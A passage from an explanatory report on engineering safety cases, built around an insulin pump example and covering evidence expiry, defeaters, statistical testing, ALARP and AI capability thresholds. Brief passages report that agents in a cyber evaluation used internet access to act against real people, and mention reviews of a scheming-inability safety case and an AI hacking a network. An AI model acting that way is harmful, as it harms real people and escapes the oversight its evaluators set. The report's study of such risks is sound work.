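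The result doesn't show that the public version could break into a real company. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. As with the pump, the claim that the test supports differs from the one that would be useful, even when the result is alarming.

OpenAI's November 2026 announcement, *GPT‑6 Cyber*, introduces a model trained specifically to find exploitable weaknesses. A safety case for such a model has to rest on safeguards. OpenAI relies on training the model to stay within an authorised scope, detecting misuse and running a programme of trusted access. Tests of what the model can do would not show whether these safeguards work, so the safety case needs different evidence. Goemans and colleagues mentioned an argument from safeguards in 2024, but their template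 does not develop it.

Test conditions have changed as well. The AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that agents in a cyber evaluation had used their internet access to act against real people. The institute paused its riskiest evaluations, then tightened internet access and added live monitoring. It had allowed the access because a real attacker would have it, so the safer tests may underestimate what a model can do. Scores from before and after the change may not be comparable, and a reader can judge whether they are only if the record describes the test method.

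### When evidence expires

A test report can remain accurate after the claim it supports has stopped being true. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a paper on AI systems that act in the physical world, warns that this can happen without any obvious failure. The cause may be a new kind of user or task, a newly discovered hazard, or a change to the system, such as new software or a recalibrated sensor.

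One change rarely affects all the evidence. Suppose the pump's manufacturer changes how the software detects a blocked tube and how soon the alarm sounds. The old blocked-tube tests no longer support the claim about the alarm, and engineers also have to recheck the failure analysis and the complaints about alarms. The sterilisation records are unaffected.

Srivastava turns this reasoning into rules. Each item of evidence has a record of the exact configuration tested, a review date, and the components on which the evidence depends. When a component changes, the default response depends on the size of the change and how much the evidence relies on that component:

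| Size of the change | Evidence relies heavily on the component | Evidence relies on it somewhat | Evidence hardly relies on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | A person rechecks the evidence | Nothing | Nothing |
| Minor | Someone repeats the test | A person rechecks the evidence | Nothing |
| Major | The evidence lapses | Someone repeats the test | A person rechecks the evidence |

When a test must be repeated, the existing evidence cannot be used for new decisions until someone repeats it, and it supports an existing permission only until a deadline. If the evidence lapses, the claim returns to "unresolved", and anyone who granted permission to operate based on that evidence must reconsider that permission. Srivastava acknowledges that a long series of patches could transform a component without triggering any of these rules. Organisations therefore need a separate limit on accumulated changes.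 Scheduled reviews catch some of what the rules miss, and many regulators require them anyway.

Evidence about an AI model can become outdated even when the model stays the same, because people outside the company find better prompts and tools for it. Goemans and colleagues therefore recommend that evaluators follow public leaderboards and developer forums. Lee and colleagues point out that when a company builds on another firm's model, the supplier may update the model without notice, leaving the company with test results for a version its customers no longer use.

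Developers also keep making their models more capable. In its documentation for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google DeepMind assumes that if a model stays below a warning level, its successors will stay below the danger level until the next scheduled tests. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) questions how long such a conclusion can last, because some of the abilities in question make a product more useful and the developer is working to increase them. It recommends that the safety case state which observed behaviour would invalidate it.

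Some researchers want safety cases to update continuously. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) traces the idea of a "dynamic safety case" to Denney and colleagues and presents a method for adjusting confidence in a claim as data arrive from the system in use. It also describes a related approach in which software counts events during operation, revises the estimated probabilities and recalculates the risk for the whole system. Lee and colleagues propose a registry of approved versions so that overseers can trace what changed between them. These methods work best for dangers that someone has already identified and decided to measure. For example, a pump that reported every dosing error would not warn its manufacturer about allergies.

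## When a belief in safety is justified

Decision-makers need a standard for when to believe a safety case, even when its evidence is up to date. A system can turn out to be dangerous despite good evidence that it was safe, or turn out to be safe even though the evidence was worthless. Philosophers have studied the same problem in asking what counts as knowledge, and Assurance 2.0 takes its standard from one of their answers.

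### Knowledge and the stopped clock

Philosophers since Plato have traditionally defined knowledge as justified true belief. On this account, Alice knows that it is two o'clock if it is two o'clock, she believes it is, and she has a good reason to believe it. In 1963 the American philosopher Edmund Gettier published two counterexamples, and few philosophers now accept the definition in its basic form. *The Indefeasibility Criterion for Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2020) illustrates the problem with a simpler case from Bertrand Russell. Alice looks at a clock that reads two and concludes that it is two o'clock. She is right, but the clock stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. Her belief is true and she has a reason for it, yet it seems wrong to say that she knows the time.

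Engineers can be in Alice's position. Suppose the rig that tests insulin pumps has jammed and passes every pump, and the pump they are testing happens to work. Their belief that the pump is safe is true and a test report supports it, but they would have believed the same of a lethal pump.

Some philosophers replied to Gettier by setting a stricter standard for what counts as a good reason. They called a justification indefeasible if it has no defeaters. A defeater is a further claim that would make the belief unjustified if the person came to accept it. "The clock has stopped" is a defeater for Alice's belief.

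This definition has a problem too. Suppose a librarian sees Tom steal a book. Tom's mother says that he is away and that his identical twin is in the library, which would defeat the librarian's belief that Tom stole it. But the mother has dementia and Tom has no twin, so her statement is itself defeated. The definition then has to exclude only defeaters that are not themselves defeated, and checking for those could go on forever.

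Rushby then sets the philosophical debate aside. Only someone omniscient could know that a safety claim is true, so everyone else has to settle for a well-justified belief. Rushby would call a safety case indefeasible when its assessors cannot imagine any new information that would make them withdraw their belief in it. Bloomfield and Rushby later required assessors to have considered every credible doubt and to be confident that none of the remaining doubts could change their decision.

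Rushby's version is weaker than the philosophers' standard. For them, Alice's justification fails as soon as the clock stops, whether or not anyone suspects it. Rushby's version is only as good as the assessors' search for doubts, which depends partly on their imagination. If Alice had never heard of a clock stopping, she might pass.

### Defeaters

*Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence* (Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, 2012) describes three kinds of defeater, taken from the philosophy of argument. The table applies them to the claim that the pump's software never commands more insulin than the user entered. The evidence for the claim is a report of 2,000 dose calculations on version 4.2 of the software.

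| Defeater | What it gives reason to think | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | The claim is false | A hospital reports that a nurse entered 0.5 units and the software commanded 5 |
| Undercutting | The claim might be false even if the evidence is correct | All 2,000 test doses were whole numbers, so no test covered decimal points |
| Undermining | The evidence is wrong | The testers ran version 4.1 by mistake |

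If the hospital's report is accurate, the claim is false and the engineers have to correct the software. Even if the other two doubts are well founded, the claim may still be true. Version 4.2 may be perfect, but the engineers' tests of version 4.1 no longer give them a reason to say so.

The engineers can respond to the doubt about decimal points by running more tests, or by narrowing the claim to whole-number doses. They might also find in the test log that the testers ran version 4.2 after all, which would refute the doubt about the version. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend keeping refuted doubts in the safety case, so that a later reviewer with the same doubt can find the answer. Their software tool marks the affected claim as unsupported until someone resolves the doubt.

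More evidence of the same kind removes some doubts but not others. Any set of test doses is only a sample, and testing more doses reduces the resulting doubt. But if the testers have the wrong version, another 20,000 calculations on it are worthless. Rushby wants assessors to eliminate every doubt that would make the evidence worthless, and to decide how much sampling is enough.

### Residual doubts

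Some doubts remain however long the engineers work. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, give the example of a system that can tolerate two faults, with good evidence that it will meet no more than two on any mission. A third fault is still possible. The assessors can accept this as a residual doubt, meaning one they have examined and consciously decided to live with, but they must write it down.

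The assessors must show that the risk from each residual doubt is below a threshold, given how likely they are to be wrong about it and the worst that could then happen. If the risk is above the threshold, the doubt is not residual, and the engineers must remove it or reduce the risk. Small doubts can also add up. For example, when an automatic code checker can't determine whether a warning is genuine, a person has to review it and may make a mistake. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that ten such warnings might be acceptable but a hundred would not.

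### How much testing would be enough?

No feasible amount of testing is enough by itself to justify a very strong safety claim, though after a major system failure the press and public often complain that the developers didn't test enough.

Suppose the pump's emergency cut-off relies on software, and the manufacturer claims that it fails less than once in 1,000 demands. (A demand is an occasion on which the cut-off has to work.) If the true failure rate were exactly 1 in 1,000, the software would pass a single test with probability 0.999 and *n* independent tests with probability 0.999ⁿ. The manufacturer wants enough tests that software this unreliable would have at most a 1 per cent chance of passing them all:

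0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.01

n ≥ ln 0.01 / ln 0.999 ≈ 4,602.9

Software must pass 4,603 tests in a row to support, with 99 per cent confidence, the claim that it fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 emergencies. This confidence level means that the tests would catch software with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 or worse at least 99 per cent of the time. It does not mean that the claim has a 99 per cent chance of being true. The calculation assumes that the tests resemble real emergencies.

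The number of tests needed is roughly 4.6 divided by the failure rate, so showing a failure rate ten times lower takes ten times as many tests. Running enough tests soon becomes impossible. Aviation rules require failures that would bring down an airliner to be so rare that nobody expects one in the working life of all aircraft of that type. Together, the aircraft of a modern type make 100 million to a billion flights of about 90 minutes each, so the rate of such failures must be no more than about one in a billion per hour.

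Bloomfield and Rushby calculate the testing time from a statistical rule of thumb. If a system has run for some time without failing, and nothing else is known about it, it has about a 50 per cent chance of running that long again without failing. For an airliner, even this level of assurance would take about a billion hours of testing, or around 115,000 years. With 1,000 copies running at once, it would still take more than a century. Reaching 99 per cent confidence, as in the pump calculation, would take 4.6 times as long.

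### What prior confidence adds

Airliners nevertheless have a good safety record. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that, even before testing, careful design and analysis give engineers reason to think that the software has few or no critical faults. Test results then add to this confidence.

Suppose assessors are 90 per cent confident that the cut-off software has no fault, and assume that if it does have one, it fails once in 1,000 demands. It then passes 1,000 tests in a row. Fault-free software would always do this, while faulty software would do it with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.368. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that the software has no fault is now:

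0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.368) ≈ 0.96

The same calculation is simpler with odds. The clean result is about 2.7 times as likely from fault-free software as from faulty software, so it turns odds of 9 to 1 that the software is fault-free into about 24.5 to 1, or 96 per cent. After 4,603 clean tests the ratio would be 100, and the assessors' confidence would rise to 99.9 per cent. The codebreakers I. J. Good and Alan Turing used ratios like this to weigh evidence in the Second World War, and Bloomfield and Rushby recommend them for safety evidence.

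The weak point is the assumption that faulty software fails once in 1,000 demands, because nobody knows how often an undiscovered fault will cause a failure. Conservative Bayesian inference, which Rushby takes from Strigini and Povyakalo, removes the need to guess by using the least favourable possibility. Let *p* be the prior probability of no fault and *q* the failure rate if there is a fault. After *r* clean tests, the probability of *m* further demands without a failure is:

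[p + (1 − p)(1 − q)ʳ⁺ᵐ] / [p + (1 − p)(1 − q)ʳ]

The table shows the result for 90 per cent prior confidence, 1,000 clean tests and 9,000 further demands.

| Failure rate if faulty | Chance that faulty software passes the tests | Chance of no failure in the next 9,000 demands |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | 96% |
| 1 in 3,800 | 77% | 93% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.9% | 99.9% |

Tests would probably reveal a fault that often causes failures, and a fault that almost never causes them would probably cause none in the next 9,000 demands. The worst case is a fault that causes a failure about once in 3,800 demands, which is rare enough to get through the tests but common enough to cause a failure later. Whatever the true rate, the assessors can therefore expect at least a 93 per cent chance of no failure, provided that their prior confidence was justified and the tests resembled real use.

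The same reasoning makes it feasible to put airliners into service. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, with 95 per cent prior confidence, a period of operation without failures supports a forecast about ten times as long. On the first day of service, the forecast only has to cover a few aircraft for a few months, and about 10,000 hours of testing might be enough. If nothing goes wrong, those months of flying with passengers aboard then provide evidence for a longer forecast.

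All of this depends on the prior confidence. Rushby interprets 90 per cent confidence to mean that if ten systems passed the same assessment, at most one would ever have a critical failure. Rushby suggests supporting the figure with the assessment method's track record. For example, no civil aircraft has had a catastrophic failure attributed to software that met the highest level of DO-178, the aviation software standard.

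Rushby maintained that this still held after the two Boeing 737 Max crashes, because the flight-control software apparently did what its requirements specified and the requirements were wrong. If so, the record supports confidence that software meets its requirements, but passengers also need the requirements to be safe. Rushby conceded that such estimates rest on "very subjective grounds" and that people must make the final decision by judgement.

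### Can a whole argument have a number?

Researchers have proposed many ways to calculate confidence in a whole safety case, usually by scoring each item of evidence and combining the scores up the argument tree. In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined 12 of these methods for NASA. Five used Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of how probabilities depend on one another. Six used Dempster–Shafer theory or related approaches, which allow for uncertainty as well as belief and disbelief, and one used weighted averages.

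Most of the proposals relied on a worked example that gave a plausible answer. Graydon and Holloway reproduced the examples where they could, then altered them but kept the original weights and rules, so that unusual settings could not explain the results. Nine of the 12 methods gave implausible results. Rushby later wrote that all 12 had failed, but Graydon and Holloway found no example they could reproduce for two of the other three, and none they could usefully alter for the third.

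In one case, they extended an argument from two hazards to 21, with favourable evidence on each, and the method scored it at 0.80 out of 1 for safety. They then replaced the evidence on one hazard with evidence that the engineers had not dealt with it. The score fell only to 0.77, because the good evidence on the other hazards outweighed the bad evidence on this one. When they relabelled 19 of the hazards as a single hazard, without changing the system or what anyone knew about it, the score dropped to 0.08.

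When Graydon and Holloway tested another method by reducing confidence that the list of hazards was complete from 99.9 per cent to 0.1 per cent, confidence in safety fell only from 90 to 86 per cent. A third method, which used a questionnaire to score hazard logs, could give an excellent score to a log written by one incompetent engineer and checked by another, because the questionnaire covered whether there was information about their competence, not whether they were competent.

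Graydon and Holloway expected supporters to reply that these cases were unusual, that assessors need some method, and that a calculation is at least systematic. They answered that only studies of typical assessors and arguments could show that bad results were rare, that a precise number from an unproven method might mislead people more than a plain judgement would, and that a systematic method is not necessarily accurate. They suggested checking whether different assessors score the same argument similarly, whether different acceptable arguments for the same system get similar scores, and whether systems with higher scores have fewer accidents.

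Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, reply that the methods were meant to do too much at once. They calculate confidence only after people have judged the argument sound, so bad evidence on one hazard would stop the assessment before anyone calculated a score. They also multiply confidence in the rest of the step by confidence that the hazard list is complete. If these are 90 per cent and 85 per cent, the result is 76.5 per cent, and it would fall to near zero if nobody trusted the list.

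They dismiss the relabelling problem as contrived, because an argument normally divides along natural lines. Their own method offers a better answer, since it can weight each hazard by its share of the risk. Suppose two hazards carry equal risk, and confidence is 95 per cent for the first and 50 per cent for the second. The weighted average is 72.5 per cent. If the first hazard is split into ten parts, each part gets a tenth of its weight and the average stays the same. If all 11 items had equal weight, the average would rise to 90.9 per cent.

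Bloomfield and Rushby have also stopped recommending their own earlier methods for general use. One method multiplied together the confidence levels of all the claims, so ten claims at 95 per cent each gave only 60 per cent for the whole, and deleting part of the argument could raise the score.

Their reply deals with the altered examples, but avoiding known counterexamples does not show that the scores are repeatable or that they predict accidents. The reply also depends on people noticing the bad evidence before the calculation begins. Bloomfield and Rushby give the numbers only a supporting role, such as helping people compare two arguments or find where more work is needed. They point out that words can mislead too, as when officials disagreed about what a "fair chance" of success meant before the Bay of Pigs invasion. They also cite the space shuttle Challenger, whose managers relied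 on risk figures that were far too low.

Goodenough and colleagues propose counting doubts instead of estimating probabilities. In their example, a program has four sections, and each could contain an error that would show up whenever that section ran. A test runs three of the sections without error, which removes three of the four reasons for doubt. They write this as 3/4 but warn against reading it as 75 per cent, because it doesn't measure how likely the program is to be correct. The count shows what work remains, but it gives a trivial doubt the same weight as a serious one. A more thorough search can also make the result look worse, since one new unresolved doubt turns 3/4 into 3/5.

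### Independent lines of argument

Engineers can strengthen a claim by supporting it in two ways. Bloomfield and Rushby consider the claim that a program has no unreachable code, meaning leftover code that should never run but that a fault might activate. Suppose testing gives 95 per cent confidence, and static analysis, which examines the code without running it, gives 90 per cent. If the two methods miss problems independently, the remaining doubt is 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005, and the combined confidence is 99.5 per cent.

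As with the pump's motor and cut-off, the multiplication is wrong if the two methods share a weakness. For example, testers and analysts might rely on the same mistaken design document. If the second method only repeats what the first covers, confidence stays at 95 per cent.

Bloomfield and Rushby allow for doubt about independence by multiplying 99.5 per cent by their confidence that the methods are different enough. If that confidence is 90 per cent, the result is 89.5 per cent, which is lower than for testing alone. This can't be right if the only doubt is about independence, because the tests are as good as before. Their alternative for overlapping evidence takes the higher of the two methods' figures, which gives a more sensible 95 per cent.

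A second line of argument can justifiably reduce confidence when it casts doubt on part of the first, a finding that Goodenough and colleagues attribute to Littlewood and Wright. For example, analysts might discover a section of code that is missing from the testers' records, which would give reviewers reason to trust the test report less.

### Separate confidence arguments

Another approach, which Hawkins favours, is to explain in words why the safety argument deserves confidence, in a separate confidence argument. In *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments*, Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues complain that authors put anything that might be relevant to safety into a single argument, often "just in case", so reviewers can easily overlook its weaknesses.

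In one method, the writers of a safety case mark each place in the safety argument diagram where a reader has to take something on trust. This may be a step from sub-claims to a claim, a context such as the hazard list, or a link from a claim to its evidence. For each mark, a confidence argument has to show that there are grounds for believing the marked item, that the writers have identified the gaps in their knowledge, and that the remaining gaps are not serious enough to cause concern.

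In the pump's safety argument, one such mark would be on the link between the dose-calculation claim and the test report. The confidence argument would cover how the engineers chose the test doses, whether they followed the procedure, and how they know which software version they ran. Its writers would also admit that nobody has tested the pump with a failing battery. Hawkins and colleagues value such admissions because they show reviewers where they might find evidence against the claim.

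The method requires a lot of writing, since even a small diagram has dozens of links. Goodenough and colleagues think that anyone writing a very large safety case may have to limit confidence arguments to the links that carry the most risk.

### Objections to indefeasibility

Critics object that indefeasibility demands too much, because nobody can rule out every possible doubt about a complex system. But assessors may leave a doubt unresolved if it would not change the decision, and they may accept weaker evidence for less critical systems, for example by requiring fewer tests. Rushby still wants every reasoning step to be deductive, so a safety case's authors must defend their list of assumptions as complete.

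Reviewers could keep inventing objections indefinitely, and authors could fill the safety case with answers to implausible ones. Rushby expects this problem to shrink as a case matures, because more and more of the new objections will repeat old ones or have answers already on record, so reviewers can dismiss them quickly. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore treat indefeasibility as the signal to stop work.

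But reviewers may also run out of objections because they all think alike. Five software engineers could agree that they had no questions left about the pump when a nurse would have raised new problems. Rushby recommends several reviewers with different points of view, partly to counter people's tendency to look for evidence that confirms their beliefs. Even then, the end of the search shows only that these reviewers have no more doubts. Goodenough and colleagues accept that no list of defeaters will be complete, and aim to find as many as is reasonable and practicable.

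Unknown hazards are a harder problem, because nobody can raise a specific doubt about a danger they have not thought of. The engineers who left allergies out of the pump's hazard log had no unanswered question about allergies. Rushby's added premise that the hazard list is complete helps, because reviewers can question how the list was made without knowing what is missing.

A long record of operation without accidents also helps justify a belief in safety, because it suggests that the system probably has no common hazards, including ones nobody has identified. It is much weaker evidence against rare hazards or those that take years to cause harm.

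Both remedies work best for familiar systems. Rushby writes that assurance depends on being able to list everything that might happen. Designers of conventional aircraft can do this partly by making cautious choices that keep the aircraft predictable. Self-driving cars are more difficult because they use opaque machine-learning software and share the road with unpredictable people. Rushby suggests gathering some of the evidence while such systems are running. At the start, though, a new kind of system has no operating record, so the calculations depend most heavily on the engineers' prior confidence. That confidence also has the least support at this stage, because the engineers cannot point to a method that has reliably found the hazards of similar systems.

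## How safe is safe enough

The top claim in the infusion pump's safety case was that the pump is "adequately safe", which was defined as the risk from every hazard being as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). Without a definition like this, engineers could agree about all the evidence and still disagree about whether to sell the pump. A regulator can instead require a new system to be no more dangerous than existing ones, or to meet a fixed numerical target.

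### What "reasonably practicable" means

The legal test comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), which HSE quotes in its guidance to inspectors. The Court of Appeal had to decide whether a mine owner could reasonably have secured an underground road against rockfalls from its roof and sides. Lord Justice Asquith held that "reasonably practicable" is a narrower term than "physically possible". The mine owner must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and may leave out a safety measure only by showing that these are in "gross disproportion" to the risk. Lord Justice Tucker added that the greater the risk, the less weight cost should carry.

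A measure that costs somewhat more than it is worth may therefore still be compulsory. HSE has no formula for when the disproportion becomes gross, but it reports a rule of thumb that its nuclear inspectors took from the 1987 inquiry into the Sizewell B power station. Under that rule, costs could be up to three times the benefits for risks to workers, twice the benefits for low risks to the public and ten times for high ones.

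HSE ignores whether a particular company can afford a measure, so a struggling firm has to meet the same standard as a rich one. If several options pass the test, the company must choose the one that leaves the least risk, even when a slightly less protective option is much cheaper. An old plant may still end up with more risk than a new one, because adding a safeguard later usually costs more than designing it in.

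Inspectors make most decisions by comparing a company's precautions with established good practice, which requires no calculation. Calculations matter more for unusual or complex hazards, where there may be no established practice to follow.

### Limits on the risk of death

ALARP alone would allow a very high risk if reducing it were expensive enough. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, published in 2001, therefore divides risks into three regions according to a person's yearly chance of being killed:

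- Unacceptable: above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for members of the public who have the risk imposed on them.
- Tolerable: between those limits and 1 in a million, provided that the risk is ALARP.
- Broadly acceptable: below 1 in a million, where HSE would not usually ask for more unless a reasonably practicable measure is available.

HSE calls these figures guidelines and admits that the upper limits "rarely bite". In 1999–2000 the risk of death for construction workers was about 1 in 21,000, far below the limit, so a building firm could stay within it and still be much more dangerous than its competitors. HSE has a separate criterion for disasters, because people object more to one accident that kills ten than to ten accidents that kill one each. It proposes treating an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if it is likely to happen more than once in 5,000 years.

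### Does the company have to buy it?

HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* works through the example of a chemical plant that might explode. The chance is 1 in 100,000 a year and the plant will run for 25 years, so the chance of an explosion in its lifetime is 0.00025. Multiplying this by the cost of the casualties gives the benefit of eliminating the risk.

| Casualties | Number | Value of preventing each | Benefit |
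|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 20 | £1,336,800 | £6,684 |
| Permanent injuries | 40 | £207,200 | £2,072 |
| Serious injuries | 100 | £20,500 | £512 |
| Slight injuries | 200 | £300 | £15 |
| Total | | | £9,283 |

HSE considers a disproportion factor above 10 unlikely here, so the company might have to spend up to about £93,000 to eliminate the risk. If a shutdown system that would do this costs £60,000, or 6.5 times the benefit, the company must buy it unless it can justify a smaller factor. If the system costs £150,000, or 16 times the benefit, then on these figures the company may refuse to buy it.

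That refusal depends heavily on the inputs. HSE's values date from 2003, and official values change. The rail industry updated its own in 2025–26, according to *Risk and Safety Intelligence Updates* from RSSB, the industry's safety and standards body. If the value of preventing a death were twice as high and nothing else changed, the spending limit would rise to about £160,000 and the company would have to buy the £150,000 system. If an explosion were three times as likely as the analysts thought, the limit would be about £280,000. HSE warns that errors of this size are possible and expects companies to show that their inputs are cautious. Discounting future benefits would lower the original limit, to about £77,000 at 1.5 per cent a year, the rate for effects on life and health in HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026).

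The way analysts set out the calculation can change the decision. Arup's *Costs and Benefits of Safety Interventions* (2025), a review for Network Rail and its regulator, found that Network Rail's tool for level crossings added maintenance savings to the benefits, whereas industry guidance subtracts them from the costs. Suppose a barrier costs £100,000, saves £50,000 in maintenance and prevents harm worth £10,000. Network Rail's method gives a cost-to-benefit ratio of 100 to 60, or 1.7, and the industry's gives 50 to 10, or 5. With a disproportion factor of 3, the company would have to buy the barrier under the first method but not under the second. Arup also found that, except at level crossings, there seemed to be no clear view of which factor to use. Network Rail has since developed a tool closer to the industry guidance.

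### When the standards disagree

European transport regulation, notably for railways, uses a rule called GAMAB, from the French for "overall at least as good". *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes it as a requirement that a new system add no more risk than the best existing ones. Civil aviation uses a fixed target of no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours. At that rate, a pilot who flies 900 hours a year would have slightly less than a one-in-a-million chance of dying in such a failure that year.

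The insulin pump shows how these standards can conflict. Suppose every overdose from a runaway motor is fatal. The pump kills 51 patients per million each year if the motor's controls and the emergency cut-off share a circuit board, as in the earlier fault tree. Moving the cut-off to a separate, sealed board reduces this to 1 per million and adds £40 to the price of a pump that lasts four years. Suppose also that the best older pumps kill 80 patients per million, and that a regulator is considering a fixed target of 0.1 per million.

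| Standard | Shared board (51 deaths per million) | Separate board (1 death per million) |
|---|---|---|
| No worse than the best older pumps | Pass | Pass |
| ALARP | Fail | Pass |
| Fixed target | Fail | Fail |

The shared board fails the ALARP test because a separate board would cost £40 and bring a much larger benefit. It would prevent 50 deaths per million patients each year, which is worth about £267 over the life of each pump at HSE's 2003 value for preventing a death. A second cut-off that removed the remaining risk would cost £500 and be worth only about £5, so under ALARP the manufacturer could leave it out. Under the fixed target, the manufacturer would have to fit it or stop selling the pump. Both designs are within HSE's upper limit for the public, so that limit would not help anyone choose between them.

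Comparison with existing systems avoids putting a price on a life, but it protects patients poorly if the existing pumps are bad, and it can't be used if nothing comparable exists. A fixed target protects everyone equally but doesn't account for the cost of meeting it. HSE also warns that fixed limits can lead to decisions based on unrealistic worst cases. Requiring the best available technology everywhere would be no better, because furniture factories would have to be as clean as medicine factories. HSE's framework combines an upper limit on risk with cost-benefit comparisons below it and good practice throughout.

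### Why AI developers use capability thresholds

Developers of frontier AI mostly set capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability at which they add safeguards, withhold the model or stop work on it. OpenAI's "Critical" rating for cybersecurity is one example.

A capability is easier to test than a risk. Evaluators can observe whether a model breaks into a simulated network. To estimate the risk, they would also need to know how many people would misuse the model, how strong their targets' defences are and how much damage would follow. They have few past cases to learn from.

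According to Ziosi and colleagues, the weakness of this approach is that the threshold is only a proxy for risk. If hospitals repaired the flaws in their software, the risk from a given model would fall while its test scores stayed the same. A threshold also doesn't show how strong the safeguards need to be. In the 2025 policies that Ziosi and colleagues compared, Meta's thresholds mainly triggered a halt to development or release, while Anthropic's and OpenAI's triggered specific safety and security standards.

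Many AI developers also argue from marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds to some baseline. This resembles the rail rule, but they have no agreed baseline. They have used human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous model and competitors' models. If each new model adds 10 per cent to the risk from the one before, every release may look acceptable, yet after ten releases the risk is about 2.6 times what it was at the start. Comparison with competitors can have the same effect, since one company's dangerous release raises the baseline for the next company's.

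### Risk limits without an accident record

Researchers have begun to estimate some AI risks directly. Ziosi and colleagues describe a 2025 method by Murray and colleagues, in which analysts choose representative scenarios and divide each into steps. For a ransomware attack, these might include finding a victim, writing the malicious software and getting someone to open it. The analysts estimate the risk without AI, use test scores and other indicators to judge how AI changes each step, and combine the estimates. Researchers have applied this method to nine models of cyber risk. It is harder to apply to loss of control over an AI system, because there are no relevant past cases. Analysts may have to rely on expert judgement, and Ziosi and colleagues say researchers have not yet properly explored how far such judgement can be trusted for frontier AI.

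If usable risk estimates existed, a numerical limit on risk would have three advantages over a capability threshold. Developers could work out whether their safeguards reduce the risk enough. Measuring total risk against the limit would also reveal a gradual rise that comparisons between successive models miss. A regulator could hold every developer to the same limit, as the US Federal Aviation Administration does with aircraft manufacturers.

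Critics reply that the numbers would be falsely precise. Suppose a scenario has five steps and the estimate for each could be three times too high or too low. If all five errors go the same way, the result could be wrong by a factor of 3⁵, or 243. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel out, but the result could still plausibly be about 12 times too high or too low. Some harms, such as discrimination, are also hard to express as a probability and a severity.

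This objection is stronger against the estimates than against the limits. A government could set a limit of a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of a certain disaster, even if nobody could measure the risk that precisely. If the estimates for a model ran from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 200,000, the developer would not have shown that the model met the limit. The danger is that the developer would report a single convenient figure from the middle of the range, and decision-makers would believe it.

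### Acceptable risk and confidence

Deciding how much risk is acceptable is separate from deciding how confident one must be that the risk is below that level. The pump's emergency cut-off had to pass 4,603 tests in a row to show with 99 per cent confidence that it fails less than once in 1,000 demands. Accepting 95 per cent confidence would reduce the number of tests to 2,995. Keeping 99 per cent confidence but allowing only one failure in 10,000 demands would raise it to 46,050. Someone who says the cut-off needs more testing could therefore want a stricter limit on failures or more confidence that the device meets the existing limit.

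For very small risks, doubt about the safety case can matter more than the risk it calculates. Suppose assessors are 99 per cent confident that the chance of a disaster is 1 in a million a year, but if the argument is wrong, the chance is 1 in 100. The overall probability is:

0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0001

The total risk is about 1 in 10,000, or 100 times the calculated risk. Almost all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong, so reducing the calculated risk further would achieve very little. The assessors would do better to look for mistakes in the argument, or to add a safeguard that works even if the argument is wrong.

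Engineers often allow for doubt by using cautious estimates, but too much caution can mislead. If they triple each of the five estimates in the earlier scenario, the product is 243 times their best estimate. ONR's *Safety cases* tells nuclear inspectors to expect a safety case to allow for uncertainty without accumulating excessive pessimism. An AI developer could set its capability threshold somewhat below the dangerous level, in case testers have underestimated the model. Under the EU's code of practice, developers should include such a margin, but Ziosi and colleagues found that they often leave it out.

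### Who decides what is acceptable?

Technical experts are best placed to judge how well the evidence supports an estimate of risk, but their expertise does not entitle them to decide how much risk other people should bear, especially when those people gain little from the activity. HSE holds that such decisions should reflect society's values. Its criterion for accidents that kill 50 or more people came from a study of the industrial plants at Canvey Island, on the Thames. Parliament discussed the findings, and ministers judged the risk just tolerable once the operators had made improvements.

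The public may also want a stricter standard than the death rate alone suggests. After four young people died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay in 1993, ministers asked for proposals to license companies that run adventure activities for the young. The historical risk of death was low, and governments normally reserve licensing for much more dangerous activities, but the public consultation supported licensing. People can make such choices sensibly only if they know the risks. HSE gave this as a reason for publishing a comparison of nuclear and other risks in 1988. Sir Frank Layfield, who led the Sizewell B inquiry, had recommended the comparison.

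AI developers have largely set their own thresholds. They know their models best, which is a good reason to ask them to estimate the risk, but they also profit from lenient thresholds. Ziosi and colleagues mention proposals to consult the public or panels drawn from different groups. Developers could ignore the advice of such panels unless a law gave a regulator or other public body the power to set the thresholds.

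## Review and audit inside the organisation

The organisation that wrote the safety case is the first to check whether it shows that the risk is acceptably low. In an internal review, people who did not write the case examine whether its argument is sound. In an internal audit, an independent department checks whether the organisation followed its own arrangements and whether its records are accurate.

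Two of the earlier doubts about the insulin pump's dose tests show why a company needs both review and audit. A reviewer notices that every test dose was a whole number and sends the case back. An auditor would have missed this, because the testers had followed the approved plan exactly. But the auditor, who may know little about dosing, compares the laboratory's log with the software archive and finds that the testers ran the wrong version. The reviewer would probably have missed that, because the test report gave the right version number.

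A company therefore needs both reviews and audits of its safety cases, because a review could miss that the tests cited in a good argument were never run, and an audit could miss that a perfectly recorded argument is bad. The official review of the Nimrod accident criticised audits that looked at the process rather than the substance, and ONR gives its inspectors the same warning.

### A safety case at a nuclear power station

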